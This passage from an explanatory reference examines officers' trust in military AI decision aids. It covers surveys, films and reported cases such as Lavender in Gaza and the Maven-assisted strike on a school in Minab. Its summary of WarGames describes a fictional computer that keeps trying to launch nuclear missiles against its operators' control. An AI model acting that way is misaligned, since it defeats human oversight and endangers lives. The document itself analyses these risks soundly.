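Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product people care about. Each participant judges imaginary products whose features vary at random. One officer might read about a system that advises a general and needs a person's approval to act, and another about a system that acts alone. The researcher compares many answers to work out how much each feature influences them, so officers don't have to explain their preferences. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*,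 Lushenko varied nine attributes of military AI, covering how forces use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight.

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that officers were generally doubtful about working with AI in an imagined war between the United States and a similarly powerful enemy. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how it was regulated. Some were willing to support adopting a system they did not trust, so an army can buy an aid that its officers approve of but don't use.

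*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, a 2024 article by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the assumption that junior personnel trust AI more because they grew up with it. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of research shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it. This agrees with the West Point survey, in which cadets were both more excited by AI and more worried about it than civilians were.

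These studies recorded opinions about systems that do not exist. An officer who wants strict oversight of an imaginary targeting aid may still accept a real one's label without checking it when tired, just as the airline pilots shut down an engine on evidence they had called insufficient. The conjoint results are better evidence of what an army would have to show its officers before they agree to use a system than of how carefully they would check it afterwards.

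Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel used much more realistic software, a rebuilt version of the interface of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened to cause heavy collateral damage, and none of the widespread automation bias that many people fear. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

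This helps balance the studies of students and pilots. But an officer who rejects a recommendation when many bystanders could die may be considering the harm a mistaken strike would do, rather than misjudging the software.

### Whether experience cures misplaced trust

In Horowitz's latest version of the three stages, knowledge and experience bring people's expectations closer to what a technology can do. He thinks training can speed this up or even let people avoid the trust gap. Whether he is right depends on what people have experience with.

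Experience with a task helps an officer notice an aid's mistakes. Someone who has studied thousands of aircraft can see when one is labeled wrongly. The cadets' skill may have helped them in this way. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones did, but even they made many more mistakes when the suggestion was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn's background score measures general experience of AI. That experience may teach people that AI systems can be wrong even when they report high confidence. But a person can earn points on the score by using a website that recommends films, which will not teach her when a radar classifier fails. The study also compared different people at one time, rather than following the same people as they learned. People who know a lot about AI may have been more careful before they learned about it.

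Crews gain experience with a particular aid in service, but neither aircraft study tested the effect of that experience. Every participant was using the adviser for the first time, and only for a few minutes. Other evidence suggests that such experience can do harm if the aid is usually right. In Tao's nuclear crisis experiment, people followed an AI's bad advice much more often if it had given good advice four times in a row. Patriot crews in 2003 knew their equipment and had been trained not to question it.

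An officer can therefore have long experience of the task and little of the system, or the reverse. An intelligence analyst with twenty years' experience may know the terrain well but not know what kind of picture confuses the new classifier, which makes her more likely to reject correct labels. Her assistant may have used the classifier every day for a year but be unable to recognise a rocket launcher without it, and is more likely to accept wrong labels. Giving both of them the same general course on AI would probably help neither very much.

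Horowitz doesn't think armed forces should always try to remove distrust completely. He suggests that a small trust gap could guard against automation bias in a system that detects missile attacks, since officers who still doubt a good algorithm will keep checking it. This does little harm when there is time to look at a second sensor, but an air defence crew may have only a minute to decide, and stopping to check could make them miss the interception.

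## Public portrayals: from WarGames to A House of Dynamite

An officer may see a missile-warning computer in a film years before she works with a real one, and her memory of it could affect how much she trusts the real system at first. A portrayal can also reach her indirectly, for example through a president who has watched the film or an official who promises that the real system works much better. The best-documented effects of films on armed forces are indirect and concern policy and publicity. Nobody has traced an officer's use of a decision aid to a portrayal she had seen.

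### A teenager, a computer and NORAD

In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, the US Air Force gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because some launch officers refused to fire during a test. A teenager dials into the computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. NORAD's screens show a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real, much as NORAD's actual screens did in November 1979. The general in charge decides to wait, and no missiles land. The computer keeps trying to launch real missiles until it learns that nobody can win the game.

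The film therefore portrays the machine in two opposite ways. In one, officers believe a false display because the computer has always seemed reliable. In the other, the machine pursues its own goal and nobody can stop it. A viewer might conclude that officers should check a display against other evidence, or that computers should have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

The break-in in *WarGames* and the film's warning about automation both came partly from insiders. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, recounts that the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, doubted that anyone could dial into a NORAD computer. They asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had helped design NORAD's software and had warned about insecure networks since 1967. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

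Lasker also met General James Hartinger, the head of NORAD. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls that Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping humans in the loop, complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of it to save time, and mentioned false alarms. This is a screenwriter's memory of a conversation about 40 years earlier. If it is accurate, Hartinger's caution came from his work, and the film repeated a view that at least one senior officer already held.

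### Reagan's question and the computer security directive

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the day after it opened. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress the following Wednesday to discuss nuclear arms. He put down his index cards, described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey replied that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

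Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and on documents from the Reagan Library. Records from 1983 and 1984 confirm the outline of his account but not the conversation.

| Part of the story | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reagan saw the film on 4 June 1983 | The White House log and an aide who was in the room |
| He met members of Congress on 8 June | The log and Reagan's own diary |
| He asked Vessey whether it could happen | Kaplan's account; neither the log nor the diary mentions it |
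| He signed the directive on 17 September 1984 | The directive itself |
| His question led to the directive | Kaplan's account; the timing fits, but there were other causes |

The White House log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), lists a 44-minute meeting about an economic summit and arms talks, but doesn't record what anyone said. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote about the meeting, a basketball team and a cabinet discussion of farm problems, but not about the film. He could easily have left out a digression about it, though he did sometimes write about films. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, "left me greatly depressed".

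Nancy Reagan may have asked the famous question first. Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who watched the film with the Reagans, told MEL Magazine that she broke the silence afterwards by asking, "Could that really happen?" The two accounts are compatible, since her husband may have repeated the question four days later.

The effect of Reagan's question is harder to establish. A CIA cover note of 7 September 1983, attached to a draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes a working group that a National Security Council official had convened to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August. The note does not mention *WarGames* or Reagan's question. It describes the addition of computers as a significant change in scope, and the role of the National Security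 Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, as controversial.

This fits Kaplan's account but doesn't prove it. A group that began work twelve weeks after Reagan asked about computers, and then added computers to an old policy, may well have been responding to him. But officials had other reasons to update the policy. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final text, gives rapid advances in microelectronics and foreign spying as reasons. Congress was working on the subject too, and a House subcommittee issued a report on computer security in April 1984, according to GAO testimony from 1985. Vessey could answer within a week only because Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who looked into the question, already knew how American spies broke into other countries' communications. The film probably drew Reagan's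 attention to a problem that specialists had understood for years, and it may have led him to issue the directive sooner.

Some later claims go well beyond the evidence. A hacker who advised the screenwriters told MEL Magazine that officials put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film. The directive has no such provision. It covers interception and unauthorised access, and would not have helped an officer tell a false warning from a true one. The magazine also states that privacy concerns kept the committee the directive created from ever forming. Congress did limit the role of the National Security Agency, but another body set up by the directive, the Systems Security Steering Group, issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* in 1986, so officials carried out at least part of the directive.

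Reagan's aides disputed the idea that films made his nuclear policy. Weinberg says that Reagan formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before he saw any of these films. A former aide similarly concluded in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's thinking without changing it. Aides have an interest in presenting a president as unswayed by Hollywood, but Reagan did give his missile defence speech in March 1983, before he watched *WarGames*.

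### The Missile Defense Agency answers a thriller

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which Netflix released in October 2025, follows American officials for the 18 minutes after they detect a single nuclear missile of unknown origin. It is heading for Chicago. Soldiers in Alaska launch two interceptors, but one malfunctions and the other misses. The defence secretary, who has just learned the odds, asks whether $50 billion has bought the country "a coin toss".

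Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the real interceptors, had written an internal memo about the film on 16 October. According to The Japan Times (2025), the memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the film came up in meetings. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reportedly upset over Netflix’s nuclear war movie ‘A House of Dynamite’* adds that staff were to "address false assumptions". The agency argued that the film's odds of a successful interception were based on earlier prototypes. It wrote that the interceptors now in service had shown a "100% accuracy rate" in tests for over ten years (quoted in NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal*).

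In *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, Grego (2025), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, counts 20 intercept tests in 25 years, of which about half failed and only three took place in the last decade. Kimball (2025), in *Film Perspective*, counts 12 hits in 21 tests, or 57 percent, and notes that the film gives a figure of 61 percent. The totals differ partly because people disagree about what counts as a hit. In 2006 an interceptor struck its target a glancing blow, which the Missile Defense Agency counted as a success but the Pentagon's independent testers did not.

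The agency's figure and its critics' figures can both be correct. If the three recent tests all succeeded, Kimball's total leaves nine hits in the 18 earlier ones, which is exactly half. The disagreement is about which tests an officer should use to predict the next launch. The agency has a reasonable case for leaving out old prototypes, just as an officer might disregard a program's errors from before a major update. But that leaves very little evidence:

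chance of three hits in a row = (chance of one hit)³

An interceptor that hits half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight. By the usual 95 percent standard, three successes cannot rule out a true success rate as low as 37 percent. The tests were also easier than a war would be. Grego writes that none included challenging countermeasures, such as convincing decoys, and that the enemy in the film doesn't use any either.

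It is plausible that both interceptors would miss, but it is not the most likely outcome. If each has the film's 61 percent chance of hitting and they fail independently, both miss about 15 percent of the time, or 25 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. A shared fault would raise these figures, and Grego notes that the malfunction in the film also occurred in three real tests. A viewer who remembers only that the interceptors failed might expect failure every time, while one who believes the memo would expect two launches to be more than enough.

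A commander's trust in an interceptor could influence what she does with a warning, even though an interceptor isn't a decision aid. In the film, a general urges the president to strike other countries before they can join the attack. An adviser who expected the defences to work would have a better argument for waiting, but she might also take more risks earlier in the crisis. The film and the memo are too recent, and the real decisions too secret, for anyone to know whether either has changed military advice.

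The Pentagon told Bloomberg that the film-makers had not consulted it. They did have help from Dan Karbler, a retired Army officer and former chief of staff at US Strategic Command. According to the memo, the plot also shows that deterrence can fail and that the country therefore needs missile defences. The film could both lower an officer's confidence in the interceptors and increase support for buying more of them.

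### Claims by officials and sellers

The memo is also a public portrayal, since it reached the press and describes a system few readers have used. Officials often have a stronger reason than film-makers to describe a particular weapon as reliable. In 2003, according to Grego, a senior Pentagon official predicted that the missile defence system would be about 90 percent effective. At the time, the system had no installed interceptors, and tests had used only prototypes. Asked about the prediction, the agency's director replied that many things go into effectiveness and "everybody can be right".

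He had a point, because an effectiveness figure means little without a description of the attack. But the figure spreads more easily than the description, since "one hundred percent" fits in a headline better than "three hits against targets without difficult decoys." An officer who hears only the number can't judge how much to rely on the system, because she doesn't know whether the tests resembled the conditions she faces.

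Officials have more reason to leave out the conditions when funding is at stake. President Trump has promised that Golden Dome, his planned national missile defence, will end the missile threat to the United States forever. Congress had allocated $25 billion to it by October 2025, and Grego reports that the administration wanted another $150 billion. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, accused the Pentagon of misrepresenting the tests and asked for the full record, including near-successes and how the tests differ from a real attack. Markey opposes the programme, but that information would help officers whether or not they support it.

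Companies that sell decision aids have a similar incentive. The West Point test suggests that a claim of extensive testing can influence future officers even when the claim is worthless.

### How a portrayal could reach a commander

A film or a sales claim can set an officer's expectations before she first uses an aid. This effect should be largest when she knows little about the system. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that 69 percent of Generation Z are unfamiliar with the American missile defence system, about twice the share unfamiliar with the consequences of nuclear war. For many young recruits, *A House of Dynamite* may be their first description of an interceptor. Officers who go on to work with interceptors will learn much more, and the film may then matter very little.

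A vivid scene can also keep its influence after training. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. A machine that turns on its makers is easier to picture and remember than the 46-cent chip that produced false warnings in June 1980. News stories can supply examples too, as when the press attributed the 2026 strike on Minab in Iran to AI.

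Vivid examples may therefore make officers watch for the wrong fault. None of the aids in the earlier cases rebelled. One had a clock error, another attached a radio reply to the wrong aircraft, and NORAD's screens showed test data. An officer who expects a dangerous machine to behave strangely may trust an ordinary display too much, although a wrong label usually looks just like a right one.

Political pressure doesn't depend on what the officer herself believes. If Kaplan is right, one question from Reagan led officials to work on a problem they had mostly neglected. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that members of Congress also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking. A commander might similarly have to restrict an aid she trusts because ministers have lost confidence in it, or use one she distrusts because they have promised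 results. Her reliance on the aid would then be a poor measure of her trust in it.

### Experiments with films and science fiction

A film's effect is difficult to measure because people choose what to watch. Researchers surveyed about 2,100 Italians before and after the release of *Oppenheimer* in 2023 and found that young people, men and graduates were more likely to see it. After adjusting for such differences, they found no change in support for using nuclear weapons, for spreading them or for removing American ones from Italy. Support for arms control talks seemed to rise, but only in some of the analyses. Only 214 people in the second survey had seen the film, so the study could have missed a small effect.

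The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, commissioned an experiment that avoided the problem of people choosing what to watch. It randomly assigned 1,000 Americans to watch the two-minute trailer for *A House of Dynamite* and another 1,000 to watch something unrelated. Kimball reports that the trailer made people less likely to say that nuclear weapons keep them safe, though 44.9 percent of those who saw it still said so. He doesn't give the figure for the other group, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. He expects the whole film to have a stronger effect, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test this. The questions were also about nuclear weapons in general, not the interceptors.

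In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. However, reminding participants of such films had no clear effect on the group as a whole. The first result may partly reflect who enjoys these films rather than the films' influence. The second may reflect how little a brief reminder in a survey adds for people who have known about the Terminator since childhood.

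Films may also make people more comfortable with machines. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues asked 379 older Americans which robots they remembered from films. Those who recalled more tended to be less anxious about robots. Familiarity may have reassured them, or people who already liked robots may have paid more attention. Neither familiarity with film robots nor a liking for robots would help an officer judge whether a target label is right.

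### Supporting what one does not trust

People who distrust military AI may still support its use. In *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023), Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that Americans were often more willing to support an AI technology than to trust it. They asked about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation, varying the features of each system. The gap was most striking for police surveillance.

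A second experiment looked for reasons. Some people feared missing out, some expected later versions to be more trustworthy, and others thought the benefits outweighed the risks or valued the gain in efficiency. Most of these reasons are sensible, so "paradox" may be too strong a word. A person can support giving air defence crews an aid that makes mistakes if she thinks the crews would make more mistakes without it. Some officers in Lushenko's war college survey would adopt a system they did not trust, and they may have reasoned the same way.

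Opinion polls have even less to do with decision aids. In the winter of 2020–21, Ipsos asked people in 28 countries how they felt about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On average, 61 percent were opposed and 21 percent were in favour. That wording excludes systems with a human in the loop. The poll also predates ChatGPT, and many respondents will since have formed an opinion of AI by using it.

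All of these studies recorded opinions, mostly from civilians, and none measured how often people followed an aid's advice. The experiments with cadets and officers described earlier did not compare people who had seen a particular film with people who had not. Opinions may also be a poor guide to behaviour, since the West Point cadets and the young civilians reported similar trust in AI but responded differently when its advice was wrong. A film could change what officers tell a pollster without changing how they use an aid, or the reverse.

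## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran, and a false report about a Chinese ship

Journalists have described three recent cases in which software may have led officers or analysts into serious mistakes. Israel used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The United States used the Maven Smart System to plan strikes on Iran, one of which hit a primary school in the town of Minab. During the same war, an American analyst used a chatbot to produce a report about a Chinese ship, and the report was false. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and neither government has published anything as detailed as the Navy's investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown.

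### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target, and early in the war the list held as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

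In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) summarizes the magazine's findings that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. That figure came from the army's own check. According to the magazine's sources, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. After this check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

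Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this is not a count of people killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its size changed with the threshold. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also a looser standard than "fights for Hamas", so more than 10 percent of the people on the list may not have been fighters.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an independent examination, because an army can require one and then accept a check that lasts 20 seconds. But the two sides also disagree about whether the software scored people at all, and outsiders have no way to settle that.

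Even if the officers' account is right, they may not have trusted Lavender too much. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because she believes the software is rarely wrong is showing automation bias, since she is using its output in place of her own search. But suppose her commander has told her that she needn't check and is pressing her for more targets, as some of the magazine's sources described. She might then approve the name even if she thinks Lavender is unreliable. A course on automation bias wouldn't change that, because she is following an order rather than acting on her opinion of the software.

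The people who gave the order are harder to describe as biased. They had commissioned a check, learned that about one name in ten was wrong, and decided to go ahead. On this account, they knew roughly how reliable the aid was and were deciding how many deaths of wrongly identified people they would accept. One can condemn that decision without supposing that anyone misjudged the aid's reliability.

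The threshold commanders set can also matter more than how carefully an officer reads each file. The figures below are invented and assume that officers catch one wrong name in five.

| Lowest score accepted | People marked | Wrongly marked | Wrong names left after officers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 400 |
| 70 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

Even if officers became twice as good at catching errors, a threshold of 50 would leave 6,000 wrong names, 15 times as many as a threshold of 90 leaves with the original, careless checks. But the higher threshold also leaves out more than 20,000 people whom the software had marked correctly, so a commander who wants a long list of targets has a reason to lower it. The officer at the screen may never learn that the threshold has changed.

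### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage. Google gave up its contract for the project in 2018 after its employees objected. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which does far more. NATO bought a version in 2025, and Keating notes that the American system is nicknamed the Pentagon's "everything app".

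Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system at a Palantir conference on 12 March 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. The system resembles the invented chain from drone to commander at the start of this reference, but a single product performs most of the steps.

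Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that a user of the targeting software plans a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The software can suggest targets and help rank them. It also takes in the output of language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarise documents.

Sources disagree about how much Claude did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Albergotti says language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Maven as a whole may have produced the suggestions, with Claude only summarising files for it, but nobody has published enough detail to tell.

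The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Air Force Times repeats. They show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Software of this kind changes quickly, so the system in use in 2026 was probably different in important ways.

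Those figures also measure how well objects are picked out in images, such as a vehicle under a tree, which is not the task that went wrong at Minab. The military knew exactly where the building stood but was wrong about who used it. A program that recognized every object perfectly could have repeated that mistake if it relied on a database for who used the building.

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said this was nearly twice the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. He confirmed in a video message that his forces used AI tools to sift data, and said that humans always made the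 final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* (2026).

### The school at Minab

On the first day, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The military had meant to strike a neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school had once stood inside the base's compound.

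The site's history comes mainly from satellite images. The Washington Post (2026) analysed them with outside experts. CNN did its own analysis, which Yuan (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. A letter from Democratic senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), adds what reporters had learned about the analysts who reviewed the site.

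| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2015–16 | A barrier and a separate entrance for the school appear |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site seems to have become a school |
| Later years | Analysts review the site several times, but nobody updates the targeting database |
| December 2025 | Images show people who appear to be playing in the yard |
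| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school |

In 2019, the analyst entered the remark in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never received it, according to The Decoder's account of a Los Angeles Times investigation. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

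Old images alone may not explain the error. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the separate entrance had existed for about three years and the play area for two, so if that date is right, someone who compared the image with an earlier one could have seen the change, as the analyst did. CNN's sources instead said that some of the target intelligence, including that for Minab, was ten years old. An image from early 2016 would have shown much less of the change.

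Counts of the dead differ. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, with at least 95 people wounded. A UN mission also counted 157. In March the broadcaster Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported the highest specific figure, 182 people, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. Estimates of the number of children killed range from 110 to 168.

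### How much the pace of targeting explains

CNN reported in July that senior Pentagon officials had pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and in its first weeks. According to Yuan's account of the report, analysts did not have time to update every entry, so they began with the targets that most directly threatened American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged. This order made sense if someone intended to finish the updates, because launchers were an immediate danger to soldiers. But it left old buildings near towns among the least-checked entries.

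As a rough estimate, checking all 1,000 targets on the first day's list would have taken 500 hours if an analyst needed half an hour to compare each one with a recent image and a public map. That is about 63 analysts working one eight-hour day. Half an hour is an invented figure. At four hours per target, the job would have taken 50 analysts ten days. Either would have burdened a staff already short of people, but the burden would have been small compared with the scale of the campaign.

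The buildings had also been there for years. Former military leaders told Albergotti that a site like this would have been a "deliberate" target, selected in advance and kept on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. The people who maintained the Minab entry had about ten years to correct it, whereas a Patriot crew has perhaps a minute to judge a radar contact. The rush before the war can explain why nobody caught the error then, but not why it had gone uncorrected for so long.

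American procedures include an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone began vetting for Minab. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the newspaper that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

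### Explanations from March to November

According to ProPublica, President Trump at first blamed Iran, telling reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, said that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, The New York Times was reporting that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and Human Rights Watch (2026) called for reform of how the military uses targeting data.

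People began to suspect AI at about the same time. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), published on 11 March, cited the site's past as a military base as a sign that AI targeting might have been involved. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with questions about AI in the Iran strikes. People had reason to be suspicious, because the press had recently reported that American forces used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic.

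On 18 March, Albergotti reported the opposite. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told him that the humans who build target lists were to blame. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. This is a fair point about software that is instructed to search, but it is little evidence of what Maven did that week. Software that takes its targets from an outdated database will pass on the errors in it, even if it is capable of searching the web.

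Crootof argued in April that the Pentagon was to blame for preventable mistakes, whatever part AI had played. She compared Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on misidentified people in 2021. An even closer precedent, which did not involve AI, is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. American databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

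In July, CNN's sources blamed people higher in the chain of command. Warnings in both databases, MIDB and MARS, had said that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Until then, the public had heard about a note that commanders never saw, but commanders had apparently seen these warnings.

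In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review had named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes of the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. The staffing cuts included Hegseth's drastic reduction of an office that Congress had created to prevent civilian deaths. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

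These explanations conflict less than their headlines do. People failed to update an entry, the entry became a recommendation in Maven, and other people approved it. Albergotti's sources spoke mostly about the first step, and Bloomberg's account adds the second. It is still disputed whether the officers who approved the strike checked less because the recommendation came from software. An outdated paper list could have led to the same strike if staff working on paper could have processed 1,000 targets in a day.

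The Pentagon has not published the review. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In July, Cohen found that Central Command still had the review and had let only a handful of officers see the details. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Also in July, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

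The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had asked it to do so for this one. Cohen's sources suspected damage control, because a similar review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director had then lost his job. An American official said instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the agency's review. Central Command had "locked down" the interviews, so officers planning further strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

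The review was still unpublished on 23 October, when David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. By then, the UN mission had found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In mid-November, the law professors Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still judging the strike's legality from the available evidence in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

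### Testing Minab for automation bias

Calling the strike a case of automation bias requires knowing that whoever approved it could have found contrary evidence but relied on the software instead. Plenty of contrary evidence existed, but some of it would have been easier for an approving officer to find than the rest.

| Evidence | Could the approving officer have seen it? |
|---|---|
| Analyst's note of 2019 | Apparently not, because it was in an unconnected tool |
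| Recent satellite images | Probably, if somebody had asked for them |
| Business listings and public maps | Yes, with a search |
| Database warnings that entries were out of date | Senior commanders could, according to CNN |

The first row describes a failure of record-keeping rather than neglect by the officer, because no search would find the note. The second and third rows fit automation bias if the officer skipped the search because Maven had already recommended the target, or simple haste if she skipped it because she had hundreds of other targets to approve before morning. The outcome is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require records of what reviewers opened or interviews about what they believed.

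Automation bias explains the warnings less well than it explains the rest of the case. A flag marking a target entry as out of date is also advice from a computer, and here it was right. In the terms of the table near the start of this reference, the commanders under-relied on the flag and over-relied on the entry beside it. A strong wish to have 1,000 targets ready would produce that combination, but a general tendency to believe computers would not.

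Commanders may have had an understandable reason for discounting the flags. If the databases marked nearly all Iranian entries as stale, the flags did not help anyone pick out the few sites that had become schools. Heeding them would have meant rechecking every entry or stopping. Officers who have used many old entries without harm may also come to see the flags as a formality, much as people respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. No source reports that this happened at Central Command, though using old data was not new. The Decoder reports that some of the data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

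Maven may have contributed by making the flags easier to miss. Nobody has reported whether its screen showed the age of an entry or the database's warning when it recommended the site. The large screens on the *Vincennes* displayed "F-14" without the single brief reply on which that label was based. If Maven displayed a naval base without the date of the last check, the approving officer would not have seen a reason for doubt that was in the database. The software contributed much less if it displayed the warning in red and she clicked past it.

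The officials Bloomberg cited presumably had some evidence of "overreliance". The term could mean that reviewers expected Maven to have checked the intelligence, or that the military had cut analysts because it believed software would do their work. The second would be a budget decision made months before anyone looked at Minab. A published review could settle this by comparing how often staff rejected Maven's suggestions with how often they rejected targets from other sources.

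### More software to check the software

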